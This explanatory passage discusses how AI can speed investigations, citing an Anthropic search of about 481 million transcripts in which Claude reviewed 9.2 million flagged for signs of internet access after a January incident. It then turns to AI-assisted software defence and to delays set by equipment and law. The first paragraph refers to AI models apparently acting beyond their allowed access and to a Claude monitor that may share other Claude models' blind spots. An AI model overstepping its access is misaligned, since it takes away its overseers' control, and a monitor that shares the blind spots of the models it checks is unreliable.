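
AI also makes some investigations much faster. After finding the January incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A simple scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those. If a person needed five minutes for each, the review would take

9.2 million × 5 / 60 ≈ 767,000 hours,

or about 380 years of full-time work. No human team would have attempted it. The search found no other cases as serious as the four already known, which is reassuring but not conclusive, because Claude was judging the conduct of other Claude models and might share their blind spots.

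Software repairs can speed up too. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* argues that AI can help defenders find and fix weaknesses on a previously impossible scale, although attackers can use the same abilities. Power companies could also use AI to compare thousands of protection settings with current loads.

The gain is smaller where equipment or legislation causes the delay. The federal report on the Texas freeze took nine months, and the last freeze protection may not be due until 104 months after the event. If AI had produced the report overnight and every later step had come nine months sooner, the total time would have fallen by only 9%. After Chatsworth, Congress acted before the NTSB had finished its report, so a faster investigation would not have made the law pass any sooner.
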